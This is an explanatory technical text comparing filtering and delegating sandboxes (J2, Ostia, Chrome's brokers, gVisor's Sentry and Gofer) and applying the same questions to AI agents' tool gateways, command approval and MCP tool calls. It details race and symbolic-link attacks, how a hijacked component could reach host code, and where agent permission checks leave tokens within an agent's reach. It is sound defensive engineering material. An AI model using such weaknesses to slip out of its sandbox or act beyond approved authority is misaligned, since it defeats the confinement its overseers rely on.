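The web server described earlier may bind a TCP socket to port 80, but not a UDP socket. In a filter, a second thread can make the server's descriptor refer to a UDP socket after the monitor has checked it. In Ostia, the client passes the socket to the broker, which receives its own descriptor, so a later swap doesn't affect the socket the broker binds. If the swap happens before the client passes the socket, the broker receives the UDP socket and can check it against the policy, which forbids binding it.

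| What an attacker changes | J2 | Ostia |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a path name or network address | The kernel module keeps a protected copy | The broker has its own copy |
| What a descriptor refers to, from another thread | J2 does not run multithreaded programs | The broker has its own descriptor |
| The working directory, from another thread | J2 does not run multithreaded programs | The broker uses its own working directory |
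| Where the working directory is in the file system | The kernel module works out the full path in advance | The broker must look up the path safely |
| A file or directory, by putting a symbolic link in its place | J2 has no complete protection | The broker must look up the path safely |

Garfinkel and colleagues say that Ostia can run multithreaded programs, which no filtering sandbox supported at the time. They considered whether the records its brokers share might create a new race, but concluded that this was not a significant problem because each broker checks for changes only between requests.

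Watson agreed that sending a whole request as a message removes syntactic races, but added that it does not remove semantic ones. A path name can still cause a semantic race in a delegating sandbox, because other processes can change which file the path leads to.

### Opening files safely

Garfinkel and colleagues acknowledge that delegation alone does not prevent all races. If Ostia's broker checked `/work/report.txt` and then called `open` with the same path name, the attacker's helper process could replace the report with a symbolic link to Ana's keys between the two steps. The broker would then open the keys with her rights and pass the descriptor to the viewer, so the attack would succeed as it does against J2.

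Recent software still has this problem. GCVE's *CWE-62 UNIX Hard Link*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists a case from March 2026 in ZeptoClaw, a personal AI assistant. Versions before 0.7.6 checked whether paths stayed within an allowed area, but the file could change after the check and before the program used it. Attackers could also bypass the checks with symbolic links and hard links.

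Garfinkel described a safer method in his 2003 paper. A program follows a path one part at a time, reading any links itself, until it reaches the file or finds that the path breaks the policy. This relies on the program's working directory being private, so no other process can change it between a check and the next call. A broker could use the method for `/work/report.txt` as follows.

1. The broker starts in the top directory, `/`. It opens `work` with an option that makes the kernel refuse links, and makes the opened directory its working directory.
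2. It checks `/work/report.txt` against the policy and finds that the viewer may read it.
3. It opens `report.txt` from its working directory, again telling the kernel to refuse links.
4. If the helper has put a link there, the call fails. The broker can then read the link, find that it leads to `/home/ana/keys.txt`, and refuse the request.

The option to refuse links covers only the last part of a path, which is enough here because each lookup has only one part. If the helper renames `/work` or replaces it with a link after step 1, the broker is still in the directory it opened.

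Garfinkel and colleagues do not list the exact calls Ostia makes, and they note that the safe way to perform some operations depends on the operating system. Ostia's brokers change directory while checking paths, which is consistent with this method.

A monitor that can only allow or deny calls cannot make its client open files this way. Most programs pass the whole path to the kernel in a single call, which the monitor cannot change. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that these races would not be a problem for a filter if every program opened files safely.

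Garfinkel had suggested two ways for a filter to force its client to behave safely. The tracing mechanism could make the client perform the safe sequence of calls, or a replacement library could make those calls while the monitor refused any other kind of file access. The monitor would check each step, so nobody would have to trust the library. But the filter would also refuse harmless calls that are hard to verify. Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL list this step-by-step approach among the remedies for filters but add that it does not work for every system call.

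Delegation therefore makes these races easier to prevent, but a filter with extra mechanisms can also prevent some. Ostia's developers could write the safe sequence once, in the broker, and use it for unmodified programs.

Hard links need a separate defence, because a hard link is an additional name for the same file and contains no path for the broker to read. If `/work/notes.txt` and `/home/ana/keys.txt` name the same file, following `/work/notes.txt` one part at a time will not reveal the other name. A client has to ask Ostia's broker to create such a link, so the broker can refuse. But if another program has already created one, a policy that checks only path names and allows `/work/notes.txt` would let the client read the keys.

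### What the line counts show

Garfinkel and colleagues counted the lines of code in both sandboxes, rounding to the nearest hundred.

| Component | J2 | Ostia |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel module | 1,400 | 200 |
| Policy engine | 1,400 | 700 |
| Rest of the monitor or broker | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| Total trusted code | 4,400 | 3,400 |
| Untrusted emulation library | None | 1,000 |

These figures exclude a few lines of assembly language in each kernel module and 1,000 lines in J2's monitor that print system calls in a readable form to help users debug their policies.

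The biggest difference is in the kernel, where mistakes matter most. J2's code for copying arguments alone is roughly 350 lines, more than Ostia's entire module. Garfinkel and colleagues spent many weeks developing J2's module and a few days on Ostia's, but they built J2 first, so experience may account for some of the time saved.

J2 and Ostia have about the same amount of trusted code outside the kernel, with 3,000 lines in J2's monitor and 3,200 in Ostia's broker. Ostia's policy engine is half the size of J2's, which Garfinkel and colleagues attribute to the work they moved into the emulation library. But the rest of Ostia's broker is 900 lines longer than the rest of J2's monitor, probably because the broker has to carry out calls and keep track of each client's directory and identity.

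Line counts are only a rough guide to security. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that the original Janus had fewer than 3,000 lines but many security problems, often because of its architecture. Experienced kernel developers maintained `ptrace`, Linux's standard tracing interface, and it had fewer than 300 lines, yet people found serious vulnerabilities in it in two successive versions of Linux. Garfinkel and colleagues use this example to show the risk of J2's larger module, but it also means that Ostia's 200 lines could contain a serious mistake.

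Ostia can confine clients to an empty directory as a second barrier, but only when it runs as root. Otherwise, files depend more heavily on the kernel module for protection.

### Later assessments

The best-known attacks on system call sandboxes were not tried on Ostia. Watson, for example, experimented on three filters, and judged from Ostia's design that it avoids races in copying arguments and file names.

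In *TxBox*, a paper about their own sandbox, Jana, Porter and Shmatikov credited Ostia and a similar system, Plash, with solving two problems of filters: race conditions and incorrect copies of the operating system's records. However, they warned that delegating sandboxes are "prone to subtle security bugs" because Unix does not let programs perform every file operation through descriptors and because the kernel's behaviour is difficult to imitate accurately.

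Their evidence comes from Plash. According to Packet Storm, a site that distributes security software, Plash replaces the standard library functions that use file names. The new versions send requests to a file server, which opens permitted files and returns descriptors, much as Ostia's broker does, but Plash needs no changes to the kernel.

Jana and colleagues cite two entries from Plash's list of known issues. One is a vulnerability involving hard links. The other is an error that `open` returns when a program uses a particular option, which appears to be a compatibility problem rather than a security hole. Neither entry shows a flaw in Ostia, but the general warning still applies because Ostia's broker also has to imitate parts of Unix.

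They also identify a limit that conventional sandboxes share. Suppose a user installs a malicious video decoder in a sandbox that lets it change files in the video folder but not connect to the network. If the decoder damages the videos and then tries to connect, the sandbox blocks the connection but cannot repair the videos. Delegation does not solve this problem, because Ostia's broker decides on each request separately and does not monitor what the client writes through a descriptor.

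TxBox instead runs the whole program in a transaction, a group of changes that the system can accept or undo together. If the program breaks the policy, TxBox undoes the program's changes to local files. Jana and colleagues note that TxBox requires more kernel changes than a delegating sandbox does.

### The time to open a file

Garfinkel and colleagues tested both sandboxes on a laptop running Linux 2.4.20, an IBM T30 that had 1 GB of memory and a Pentium 4 processor with a speed of 1.8 GHz. They turned off other system services. Opening a file took 3.92 microseconds (millionths of a second) without a sandbox, 20.42 in J2 and 31.16 in Ostia. The total for each sandbox breaks down as follows.

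| Part of the work | J2 (µs) | Ostia (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| Intercepting the call | 8.70 | 11.42 |
| Checking the policy | 3.27 | 9.26 |
| Other work in the kernel | 4.53 | 6.56 |
| Total | 20.42 | 31.16 |

Ostia's developers estimated how much time interception added by using `geteuid`, a call that does almost nothing except return a user ID. They then timed `open` with the policy engine turned off to find how long policy checks took. The remaining time went to other kernel work, such as copying data and passing descriptors between processes.

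Ostia took 10.74 microseconds longer than J2, and policy checks account for 5.99 microseconds of the difference. J2's policy engine mostly compares text, while Ostia's often makes several system calls for one path. At least some of this extra time is probably spent on the safe file lookup that J2 lacks, so the two totals are for different levels of protection. Neither sandbox was heavily optimised, and Garfinkel and colleagues expected they could make both much faster.

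### The effect on whole programs

Most programs do more than open files, so the sandboxes slow them down much less than one might expect from these figures. Garfinkel and colleagues timed three tasks typical of sandboxed programs, and a software build as a worst case.

| Task | No sandbox | J2 | Ostia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving 5,000 web pages | 10.85 s | 10.88 s (0.2% slower) | 10.90 s (0.5% slower) |
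| Decompressing a 31 MB file | 3.13 s | 3.13 s (0.0%) | 3.13 s (0.0%) |
| Converting a 48 MB audio file | 14.91 s | 14.94 s (0.2% slower) | 14.92 s (0.0%) |
| Building the program gzip | 8.12 s | 8.78 s (8.1% slower) | 10.11 s (24.5% slower) |

The differences in the first three rows are too small to show which sandbox is faster. These tasks make few calls that either sandbox has to check. The web server also handled one page at a time, so J2's single monitor had no competing requests to handle.

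The build unpacked, configured and compiled fewer than 10,000 lines of code and made many restricted calls. Ostia added about 2 seconds, three times as much as J2, even though it added less than twice as much time as J2 when opening a file. This is probably because a build starts many short-lived programs, and Ostia has to create a broker for each new process and reload the emulation library for each new program. Short-lived programs also have less time to benefit from the library's shortcut for repeated calls.

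Garfinkel and colleagues considered a 25% slowdown acceptable for a task that users would rarely sandbox. They also compared that slowdown with published results for other filters on tasks with many system calls, which were about 31% for Systrace and 41% for MAPbox. We can't rank the systems from these results because the tests used different programs and machines, but they suggest that filters are not always faster than Ostia.

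### One monitor or many brokers

Another test opened and closed files a million times, with the work split equally among different numbers of processes. Without a sandbox, it took about 3.9 seconds regardless of the number of processes.

| Number of processes | Time in J2 | Time in Ostia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.89 s | 31.07 s |
| 10 | 22.79 s | 31.62 s |
| 25 | 29.12 s | 32.71 s |
| 50 | 55.48 s | 32.77 s |
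| 100 | 375.96 s | 31.87 s |

J2 was faster than Ostia with up to 25 processes, but with 100 it took almost 12 times as long. Garfinkel and colleagues attribute the slowdown to J2's single monitor, which handles requests one at a time, while each process in Ostia has its own broker.

Queues alone may not explain the result. The laptop had only one processor and the number of file operations never changed, so waiting should not have added so much to the total time. Each request must also have taken more processor time. A possible cause is `select`, which J2's monitor calls to find waiting clients, because it has to examine more descriptors as the number of clients grows. Garfinkel and colleagues did not measure the effect of `select` separately.

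Whatever the cause, the test compares one shared monitor with many brokers, so it does not show that filters in general scale badly. The original Janus was also a filter, but it gave each client process its own monitor. The developers switched to a single monitor in J2 because they expected it to reduce overhead under load. A filter can use either arrangement, but a delegating sandbox with a single broker that handles one request at a time can deadlock, as described earlier.

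## How do Chrome and gVisor use brokers?

The Chrome browser and the container sandbox gVisor, both from Google, use brokers. Both systems take authority away from clients with restrictions that Windows and Linux already offer, whereas Ostia needed its own kernel module to do this.

Chrome divides its work among several processes. A renderer turns a web page's code into what the user sees, so it has to process whatever a hostile site sends. The browser process manages windows and tabs and keeps the user's ordinary rights. Most of Chrome's code comes from the open-source project Chromium. Chromium's *Sandbox* describes the Windows sandbox, calling the browser process the "broker" and a sandboxed process, such as a renderer, a "target". The target is the client, and *Sandbox* assumes that it is running malicious code almost from the moment it starts.

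### How Chrome removes a renderer's authority on Windows

Windows gives each process a token that identifies its user and the user's groups. Files and many other objects have a list of who may use them. When a process tries to open an object, Windows compares the token with this list.

For each renderer, Chrome makes a restricted copy of the user's token with no special privileges. The copy still contains the user's identity and groups, but Windows can use nearly all of them only to deny access to an object, not to grant it. Chrome also adds a second set of identities, which contains only a null identity that belongs to nobody. Windows opens an object only if both sets pass the access check, and hardly any object grants access to the null identity. Chromium's developers consider it "near impossible" to find an existing resource that Windows would open for this token.

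Some actions don't involve an object with an access list, so the token cannot prevent them. Chrome therefore puts each renderer in a job object, which Windows uses to set limits on a group of processes. The job stops the renderer from using the clipboard, changing the display settings or starting another process. It could also limit memory and processor time, but Chromium does not currently use it for this.

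Window messages need a separate restriction. Programs with windows on the same Windows desktop can send each other messages without any security check, and attackers have used these messages to take control of programs with more privileges. Chrome puts its sandboxed processes on an additional desktop that never appears on screen, because Windows does not allow messages to pass between desktops.

Chrome also gives renderers the lowest of Windows's five integrity levels. By default, a process can read an object at a higher level but cannot write to it. Chromium's developers call this restriction "a bit redundant" because the others already block more, but they keep it as an extra layer with no visible effect on speed.

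These mechanisms depend on Windows having an access list to check. Drives in the FAT format don't store one, so a hijacked renderer could read and write files on such a drive if it guessed their paths. For network access, Chromium can add an App Container, a Windows feature that denies connections to any process without a specific permission.

A renderer cannot start with all these restrictions, because Windows opens many files and other resources while it loads a program. Its first thread therefore briefly has a second, more powerful token. When the renderer has finished starting up, it calls `LowerToken()`, which permanently discards this token. Ostia's clients enter the sandbox before loading begins, and their brokers open the files that the loader needs. Chromium's method needs no policy rules for start-up, but if the renderer opens a sensitive resource before calling `LowerToken()` and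 leaves it open, an attacker can use it afterwards to escape.

### How the browser process gives access back

A handle is the Windows counterpart of a Unix file descriptor, and one process can duplicate a handle into another. Chrome's browser process acquires almost everything that a renderer uses and then duplicates the handles into the renderer.

This works well for code that Chromium's developers can change, because it can ask the browser process for what it needs. Other code calls Windows functions directly and expects them to work. For this code, the sandbox has exceptions, which forward particular Windows calls to the broker. Chromium's developers give this example of a rule that creates one:

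`AddRule(SUBSYS_FILES, FILES_ALLOW_READONLY, L"c:\\temp\\app_log\\d*.dmp")`

The rule lets a target read any file in `c:\temp\app_log\` whose name begins with `d` and ends in `.dmp`. (The code doubles each backslash because a single one has a special meaning in C++.) Suppose code in the target tries to open `c:\temp\app_log\domino.dmp` for reading.

1. The broker has already set the policy before starting the target, and nobody can change its rules while the target runs.
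2. The code calls the usual Windows function for opening a file. The sandbox has patched this function inside the target, so the call goes to the sandbox's own code.
3. That code compares the request with a copy of the policy in the target. It finds the matching rule and sends the request to the broker.
4. The broker checks the path and the type of access against the policy again.
5. The broker opens the file with its own authority and returns the result to the target, which can now read the file.

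A request to read `c:\temp\app_log\notes.dmp` would fail because the name begins with the wrong letter. A request to write to `domino.dmp` would also fail, because the rule allows only reading. The broker can also repeat the call with different arguments, much as Ostia's broker can open a substitute file. Similar rules can cover new processes, named pipes (which carry data between processes), objects that processes use to coordinate their work, and the registry (where Windows stores settings).

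### Why removing the patches does not help an attacker

The patches to Windows functions and the messages to the broker are there for compatibility, since they let unmodified code work in the sandbox. Chromium's developers write that the patches and messages do "not provide security".

The patches are in the target's own memory, so malicious code can remove them, but doing so only cuts it off from the one mechanism that could have opened `domino.dmp`. If the code then tries to open the file directly, Windows checks the restricted token and refuses.

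The policy check inside the target has a similarly limited role. It saves time by rejecting requests that the broker would deny anyway. An attacker who changes the target's copy of the policy can send the broker more requests, but the broker still checks every one against its own copy.

Chromium's developers follow the general principle that "Emulation is not security", so they do not let the sandbox rely on patching or translating code for protection. Ostia's emulation library is outside the trusted computing base for the same reason. Chromium's sandbox protects the user's files by denying the target the authority to open them, although a flaw in the broker's checks could still give an attacker access.

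### Chrome's brokers on Linux

Linux has no equivalent of the restricted token, so Chrome combines other features to get a similar result. One is namespaces, which give a process its own view of resources such as the network or running processes. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, a helper program puts the renderer in new namespaces where it cannot access the network directly or see other processes. The helper also confines the renderer to an empty, read-only directory and removes its special privileges. A seccomp filter then restricts which system calls the renderer can make. How many of these protections work depends on the kernel version.

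On Chromium's mailing list, jiang (2023), in *How does chromium renderer access filesystem on linux?*, noted that the renderer's filter returned an error for file calls instead of forwarding them to a broker, and asked how renderers could use files at all. Matt Denton of Google replied that a renderer either starts with the file descriptors it needs or receives them later from the browser process over a Unix domain socket. He added that Chrome's code has to request them explicitly through Mojo, Chromium's system for sending messages between processes, because seccomp filters cannot check file paths.

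This method does not suit every Chrome process. Some use third-party libraries, for example to play sound or draw graphics, and Chromium's developers often have only the compiled code, so they cannot rewrite the libraries to use Mojo. Denton explained that each utility process, the type that often contains such code, therefore has a separate broker, and Chrome automatically redirects the process's `open` calls to it.

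1. Before the process enters the sandbox, it forks a copy of itself. The copy becomes the broker and keeps the ability to open files.
2. The original process enters the sandbox. When a library later calls `open`, the seccomp filter blocks the call, and the kernel sends the process a signal called `SIGSYS`.
3. The signal starts a handler function inside the process, which puts the details of the call in a message and sends it to the broker over a Unix domain socket.
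4. The broker checks the request, carries it out if the policy permits and returns the result. The handler passes this to the library as the result of its original call.

The handler does the job of Ostia's emulation library, and seccomp's signal replaces the redirection in Ostia's kernel module. Chromium's configuration code (2021) defines the broker's policy as a set of permitted operations and a list of permitted files. The broker can take over calls that open files, check whether a file is accessible, rename or delete a file, read a link or create a directory (Chromium's *broker_process.cc*, 2012).

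As on Windows, the client normally checks each request first. Chromium's developers commented in *broker_process.h* (2012) that outside libraries "typically try to open all sorts of stuff they don't really need". The broker is single-threaded and has only one channel for requests, so it helps if the client rejects forbidden requests before sending them. Chromium can run the same permission test on either side of the channel, which reduces the risk that the two checks disagree. If they did, security would depend only on the broker's check.

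Chromium also restricts some of the brokers themselves. In an older policy for AMD graphics hardware, the broker had the same seccomp filter as the graphics process, except that it could also check and open files. On systems other than ChromeOS, it could delete files too, because it sometimes created temporary ones. An attacker who took control of this broker would gain those extra calls but not the full range of Linux system calls.

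### The Sentry handles system calls itself

A process that has lost its authority to open files can still make other system calls. If the kernel has a bug, one of those calls may let an attacker bypass the kernel's permission checks. Chromium's developers acknowledge that they have no practical way to stop sandboxed code on Windows from calling the kernel. They reduce the danger by blocking some groups of calls, including those to `win32k.sys`, a component of the Windows kernel.

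gVisor approaches this problem by giving the program a different kernel to call. It runs containers, which normally share the kernel of the machine they run on, known as the host. A program in an ordinary container can therefore attack the whole machine through a kernel bug. The developers describe one such bug, Dirty Cow, in gVisor's *Security Model*. A program could open a particular file and use several threads to trigger a race inside Linux, which gave it control of memory belonging to the system.

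gVisor's main component is the Sentry, an ordinary process that does the work of a kernel for the program in the container. Its developers wrote their own versions of Linux's system calls, file systems, networking and memory management in the programming language Go. When the program makes a system call, the Sentry handles it with this code. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, it never passes the program's call through to the host kernel.

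When the program calls `getpid` to find its process ID, the Sentry can look up the ID in its own table of the sandbox's processes without making a host call. If one process in the sandbox waits for data from another, the Sentry may need the host to pause and wake them. The Sentry then makes a different call, `futex`, to the host. The program chooses neither that call nor its arguments, so it cannot send the host kernel a carefully constructed request.

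The disadvantage is that a program can use a Linux feature only if gVisor's developers have written their own version of it. They do not try to reproduce every specialised feature, and they leave out some that would expose more of the host.

### "Is this just a ptrace sandbox?"

gVisor has to intercept every system call that the program makes. By default it uses seccomp for this, and some versions have used `ptrace`, Linux's tracing interface. Both are familiar from filtering sandboxes, so gVisor's developers answer the question "Is this just a ptrace sandbox?" in their documentation. Their answer is no.

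They give two reasons why a sandbox that uses `ptrace` to approve calls is weaker. The program still has direct access to part of the host's system call interface, so the sandbox may approve a call that triggers a kernel bug. The sandbox also can't avoid check-to-use races unless it forbids multithreaded programs, as J2 does.

When gVisor uses `ptrace`, an intercepted system call never continues into the host kernel. The Sentry handles the call, puts the result where the program expects it and lets the program resume. No approved call waits to run, so another thread cannot change a call between its check and its execution.

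Interception matters more for security in gVisor than in Chrome, because a program in gVisor cannot switch off the host kernel's interception, while a Chrome renderer can remove patches from its own memory. But interception alone would not be enough, since J2 also intercepts calls. gVisor protects the host by never letting the program's own calls reach the host code that would carry them out.

### Why the Sentry needs a broker

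The Sentry resembles a broker because it carries out operations for an untrusted program. But gVisor's developers do not trust it either. In their post on gVisor's file system design, they explain that the Sentry shares an execution context with the untrusted application, so they assume that an attacker may take control of it. A hostile program can send malformed system calls to the Sentry just as it could to Linux, and the Sentry has to reproduce much of Linux's behaviour.

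To make such an attack difficult, the developers wrote the Sentry in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C programs. They keep the code that could bypass this protection in separate, clearly labelled files, and they continuously test the Sentry with unusual inputs. They also limit what a hijacked Sentry could do. *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024) describes a seccomp filter on the Sentry's own host calls as the sandbox's second layer of defence. The host kernel checks every call the Sentry makes against this filter, which normally blocks calls for starting other programs or making network connections directly.

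The Sentry still needs files from outside the sandbox. It gets them from the Gofer, a separate process that gVisor's developers describe as "slightly-more-trusted". For access to the host's files, the Gofer is the broker, and its client is the whole sandbox, both the program and the Sentry.

Google first built the Gofer to handle files on other machines. Programs inside the company used remote file systems that required secret keys and other credentials. If the Sentry had held these credentials, an attacker who took control of it could have stolen them. Google's developers instead gave the credentials to the Gofer, a trusted process outside the sandbox that fetched files for the Sentry. Credential injection for AI agents also keeps credentials in a trusted process outside the sandbox.

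The developers also used Gofers for local files because it was simpler to handle both kinds of file the same way. When Google open-sourced gVisor as `runsc`, it kept this design and gave each container its own Gofer. Local files need no secret key, so the original reason for the Gofer did not apply to them, but it still controlled which parts of the host's file system the sandbox could use.

To see how this worked, suppose Ana runs her document viewer in gVisor and makes her `/work` directory available in the container. The viewer then calls `open("/work/report.txt")`.

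1. The host kernel intercepts the call, and the Sentry handles it with its own file system code.
2. The Sentry sends a request to the Gofer, which looks up the file in the container's file system and opens it.
3. The Gofer gives the Sentry access to the open file, normally by sending a descriptor.
4. The Sentry gives the viewer a number that refers to an entry in the Sentry's own table. The viewer never has a host descriptor.

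Unlike in Ostia, the viewer then has to read the file through the Sentry, which reads it from the host when necessary.

### Directfs moves file operations into the Sentry

Sending requests between the Sentry and the Gofer took time, and some programs open or examine thousands of files. In March 2023, *Goferless Filesystem Available* (Ranjan, 2023) announced directfs, an option that lets the Sentry work on the container's files itself. This went against gVisor's established position. In a post dated 8 May about another way to speed up file access, gVisor (2023) explained that the sandbox had no direct access to the container's file system because it was untrusted. By 18 May, directfs was the default.

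Directfs relies on Linux's mount namespaces. Linux builds a directory tree by mounting file systems, which means attaching each one at a place in the tree. A process in its own mount namespace can have a different tree from the rest of the machine. With directfs, gVisor prepares the container's files as follows.

1. The Gofer enters a new mount namespace and assembles a tree that contains only the container's files. It makes this the top of its own file system, so that it can no longer reach the host's other files by path name.
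2. The Sentry enters a separate mount namespace, where the top directory is empty.
3. The Sentry asks the Gofer for access, and the Gofer sends it a descriptor for each mount in the container's tree.
4. When the viewer asks for a file, the Sentry makes the host call itself. It uses `openat`, a version of `open` that starts looking from a directory identified by a descriptor.

The Gofer used to handle each file operation, but now it can give the Sentry access to a whole directory tree at once. The Sentry can then open any number of files in that tree without sending more requests to the Gofer.

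For this to work, the Sentry's seccomp filter had to allow `openat` and similar calls, which it had previously blocked. The developers also gave the Sentry the same privileges as the Gofer, including two that bypass Linux's ordinary checks on who may read, write or search files and directories. Without these privileges, the Sentry could not perform all the operations the Gofer had performed for it.

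The developers kept several restrictions to stop a hijacked Sentry from using its new powers outside the container. The filter requires every `openat` call to include `O_NOFOLLOW`, the option that refuses a symbolic link in the last part of a path. A seccomp filter can check this option because the program passes it as a plain number. The Sentry also has no access to `procfs`, where Linux provides information about running processes. gVisor makes sure the Sentry starts without a descriptor for any host directory outside the container.

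If an attacker replaced `report.txt` with a link to `/home/ana/keys.txt`, the Sentry would fail to open it. A link earlier in the path could redirect the lookup. If that link begins with `/`, Linux starts from the Sentry's root directory, which is empty. If it uses `..`, the lookup cannot go above the mount that the Gofer supplied. An attacker can therefore make a path lead to a different file in the container, but not to Ana's keys, which are outside it.

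### What directfs gained and what it now depends on

gVisor's developers measured directfs on directories shared from the host, which they considered more realistic than the container's own root directory. A test that repeatedly called `stat`, which returns information about a file, ran more than twice as fast. They warned against applying this result to whole programs, since few programs do nothing but call `stat`. On more realistic workloads, directfs reduced the total time by 12%, and in one test it reduced the time to load Ruby, a programming language, by 17%.

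The developers said that, for security, they now relied less on system call filters to stop bad behaviour and more on Linux's file system isolation.

| | Directfs off | Directfs on |
|---|---|---|
| Who opens `/work/report.txt`? | The Gofer | The Sentry |
| What does the Gofer supply? | The result of each file operation | A descriptor for each mount |
| What does the Sentry's filter allow? | No operations that look up files on the host | `openat` and similar calls, with restrictions |
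| What privileges does the Sentry have? | Fewer than the Gofer | The same file privileges as the Gofer |
| What confines a hijacked Sentry to the container's files? | The Gofer, and a filter that blocks direct file calls | Linux's mount isolation, and a filter that refuses links |

The change may not give a hijacked Sentry access to many more files, because even with directfs off it could request the container's files from the Gofer. The larger difference is that a hijacked Sentry can now call much more of the host kernel's file system code directly, with arguments the attacker chooses. The attacker can therefore reach any bug in that code without going through the Gofer.

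When gVisor's developers introduced directfs, they concluded that the Gofer had been "overly restrictive" for local files and that they could bypass it without compromising security. In gVisor's current documentation, *Filesystem* more cautiously describes directfs as providing "reasonable security" with good performance, and says that turning it off increases security. This description is more accurate, since the Sentry has a stricter filter and fewer privileges when directfs is off.

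Dangerzone converts suspicious documents into safer PDF files, and it runs the conversion in gVisor. In 2024, Etienne Perot turned off directfs for Dangerzone (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024, *Commit graph*). He noted that directfs allowed `openat`, although with severe restrictions, and that Dangerzone did not need the extra speed. Pyrgiotis turned directfs back on in October because disabling it caused problems on Tails, a privacy-focused version of Linux, and Métaireau turned it off again three weeks later.

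gVisor's documentation is inconsistent about whether the Sentry can open files. On its security page, one list correctly makes an exception for directfs, but a list of principles further down still rules out opening new files altogether. Directfs remains on by default, so the Sentry in a standard installation can open files in the container. An administrator who wants the older behaviour has to start gVisor with `--directfs=false`.

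When directfs is on, the Gofer still decides which directory trees the Sentry receives. It also runs under its own seccomp filter, installed "in case it's compromised" (gVisor's *package filter*, 2025). Developers can extend the Gofer to serve files from other sources, such as encrypted storage or a network service. Each extension has to declare any additional system calls it needs, so that the filter can allow them and continue to block the rest.

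### Ostia, Chrome and gVisor compared

The brokers in these three systems differ in how much they hand over at once, and in what restricts the broker itself.

| System | What does the client lose? | Who acts for it? | What does the client receive? | What still restricts the broker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostia | Direct use of calls such as `open` and `socket` | A broker for each client process | A descriptor, a result or an error | Linux's ordinary permission checks on the identity it adopts |
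| Chrome renderer on Windows | Access to nearly all protected Windows objects | The browser process | A duplicated handle, a result or an error | The limits on the user's ordinary account |
| Chrome utility process on Linux | Direct access to the file system | A separate system call broker | A descriptor, a result or an error | The broker's policy, and in some cases a seccomp filter |
| gVisor with directfs off | The program's direct use of host calls, and the Sentry's ability to open host files | The Sentry for most calls, and the Gofer for files | The Sentry's answer to the program, and a descriptor or result from the Gofer to the Sentry | The Gofer's seccomp filter and mount namespace |
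| gVisor by default | The program's direct use of host calls, and the Sentry's access to files outside the container | The Sentry, using access that the Gofer supplied | The Sentry's answer to the program, and a descriptor for each mount from the Gofer to the Sentry | The Gofer's seccomp filter and mount namespace |

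## When is an AI agent's tool gateway a filter, and when does it act for the agent?

The questions that distinguished J2 from Ostia also help classify AI agents' tool gateways: who checks the request, who performs the operation, and whose authority does the operation use?

Suppose Ana has an AI agent that helps her maintain a website. The site's code is in `acme/site`, a repository on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Someone reported a broken link on the site as issue 41 in the repository. Ana has fixed the link, and she tells the agent to "comment on issue 41 in acme/site".

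To post the comment, a program has to send GitHub a message over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The message begins with `POST /repos/acme/site/issues/41/comments` and contains the text of the comment. One of its headers, which are lines of information about the message, carries a token, a secret string that GitHub accepts as proof that the message comes from Ana's account. Anyone who has the token can use the authority it gives on GitHub.

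Performing an operation on a web service means writing a message and sending it. Ostia's broker both chose the system call and made it, but with a web service, one program can write the message and another can send it. Four arrangements are common.

| Arrangement | Who checks? | Who writes and sends the message? | Who holds the token? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command approval | A rule in the agent's software, or Ana | The agent does both | The agent | Filter |
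| Token forwarding | The gateway | The agent usually writes it, and the gateway sends it | The agent | Filter |
| Credential injection | The gateway | The agent writes it, and the gateway sends it | The gateway | Mixed |
| Tool service | The gateway | The gateway does both | The gateway | Broker |

"The agent" here includes any program the agent starts. People call all four arrangements "gateways", so you can't tell from the name whether the agent still has the power to act.

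### Command approval

Many coding agents work by running shell commands. GitHub has a command-line program called `gh`, and Ana's agent could use it like this:

`gh issue comment 41 --repo acme/site --body "The link works now."`

The `permissions.ask` setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes the agent ask the user before running certain commands. According to Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, the project uses it for commands whose effects other people can see, such as `git push`, which uploads code, and `gh pr create`, which proposes a change. With a similar rule for comments, Ana's request would go as follows.

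1. The model requests the `gh` command.
2. Claude Code finds that the command matches the rule and asks Ana, who says yes.
3. Claude Code starts `gh` on Ana's machine.
4. `gh` finds Ana's token, writes the message and sends it to GitHub.

`gh` has to be able to read the token. Apache Magpie's *RFC-AI-0002* gives a command that fetches a GitHub token from a password manager and passes it to Claude Code in the environment variable `GH_TOKEN`. Environment variables are named values that a program normally passes to the programs it starts.

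This arrangement is a filter, even though a person does the checking. Ana's approval only lets the agent's own command continue, as a J2 monitor's "allow" does, and the command runs with a token the agent already has. If Ana approved every command, the agent could do anything on GitHub that the token permits.

Claude Code can also run shell commands in a container that limits which files they can reach. The container can keep `gh` away from Ana's other files, but `gh` still has her token. According to Apache Magpie, Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files run outside the container with the user's privileges, so denial rules have to restrict them. navikt's *cplt*, which runs the coding agent Copilot in a sandbox, intercepts `git` and `gh` commands and can block those that upload code, merge changes or publish releases. This guard is a filter too, although cplt separately denies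 access to credentials by default.

### Tool calls in the Model Context Protocol

An agent can also post the comment through a tool made for the purpose. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how an agent's software finds and calls such tools. Without a common protocol, each pairing of an AI product with a service would need its own connecting software. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* in the Japanese trade publication @IT. The current version is dated 28 July 2026. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, set 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

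An MCP server is a program that offers tools. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) explains, the agent's software sends the server a `tools/list` request and receives each tool's name, description and input schema. The schema lists the tool's arguments and their types. For a tool that comments on issues, it might require a whole number for the issue and text for the repository and the comment. The model chooses a tool, and the software sends a `tools/call` request such as this one, which leaves out some required information about the protocol version and the software:

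```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "add_comment",
    "arguments": {
      "repository": "acme/site",
      "issue": 41,
      "body": "The link works now."
    }
  }
}
```

The specification requires servers to validate all inputs and control access to their tools. It only recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

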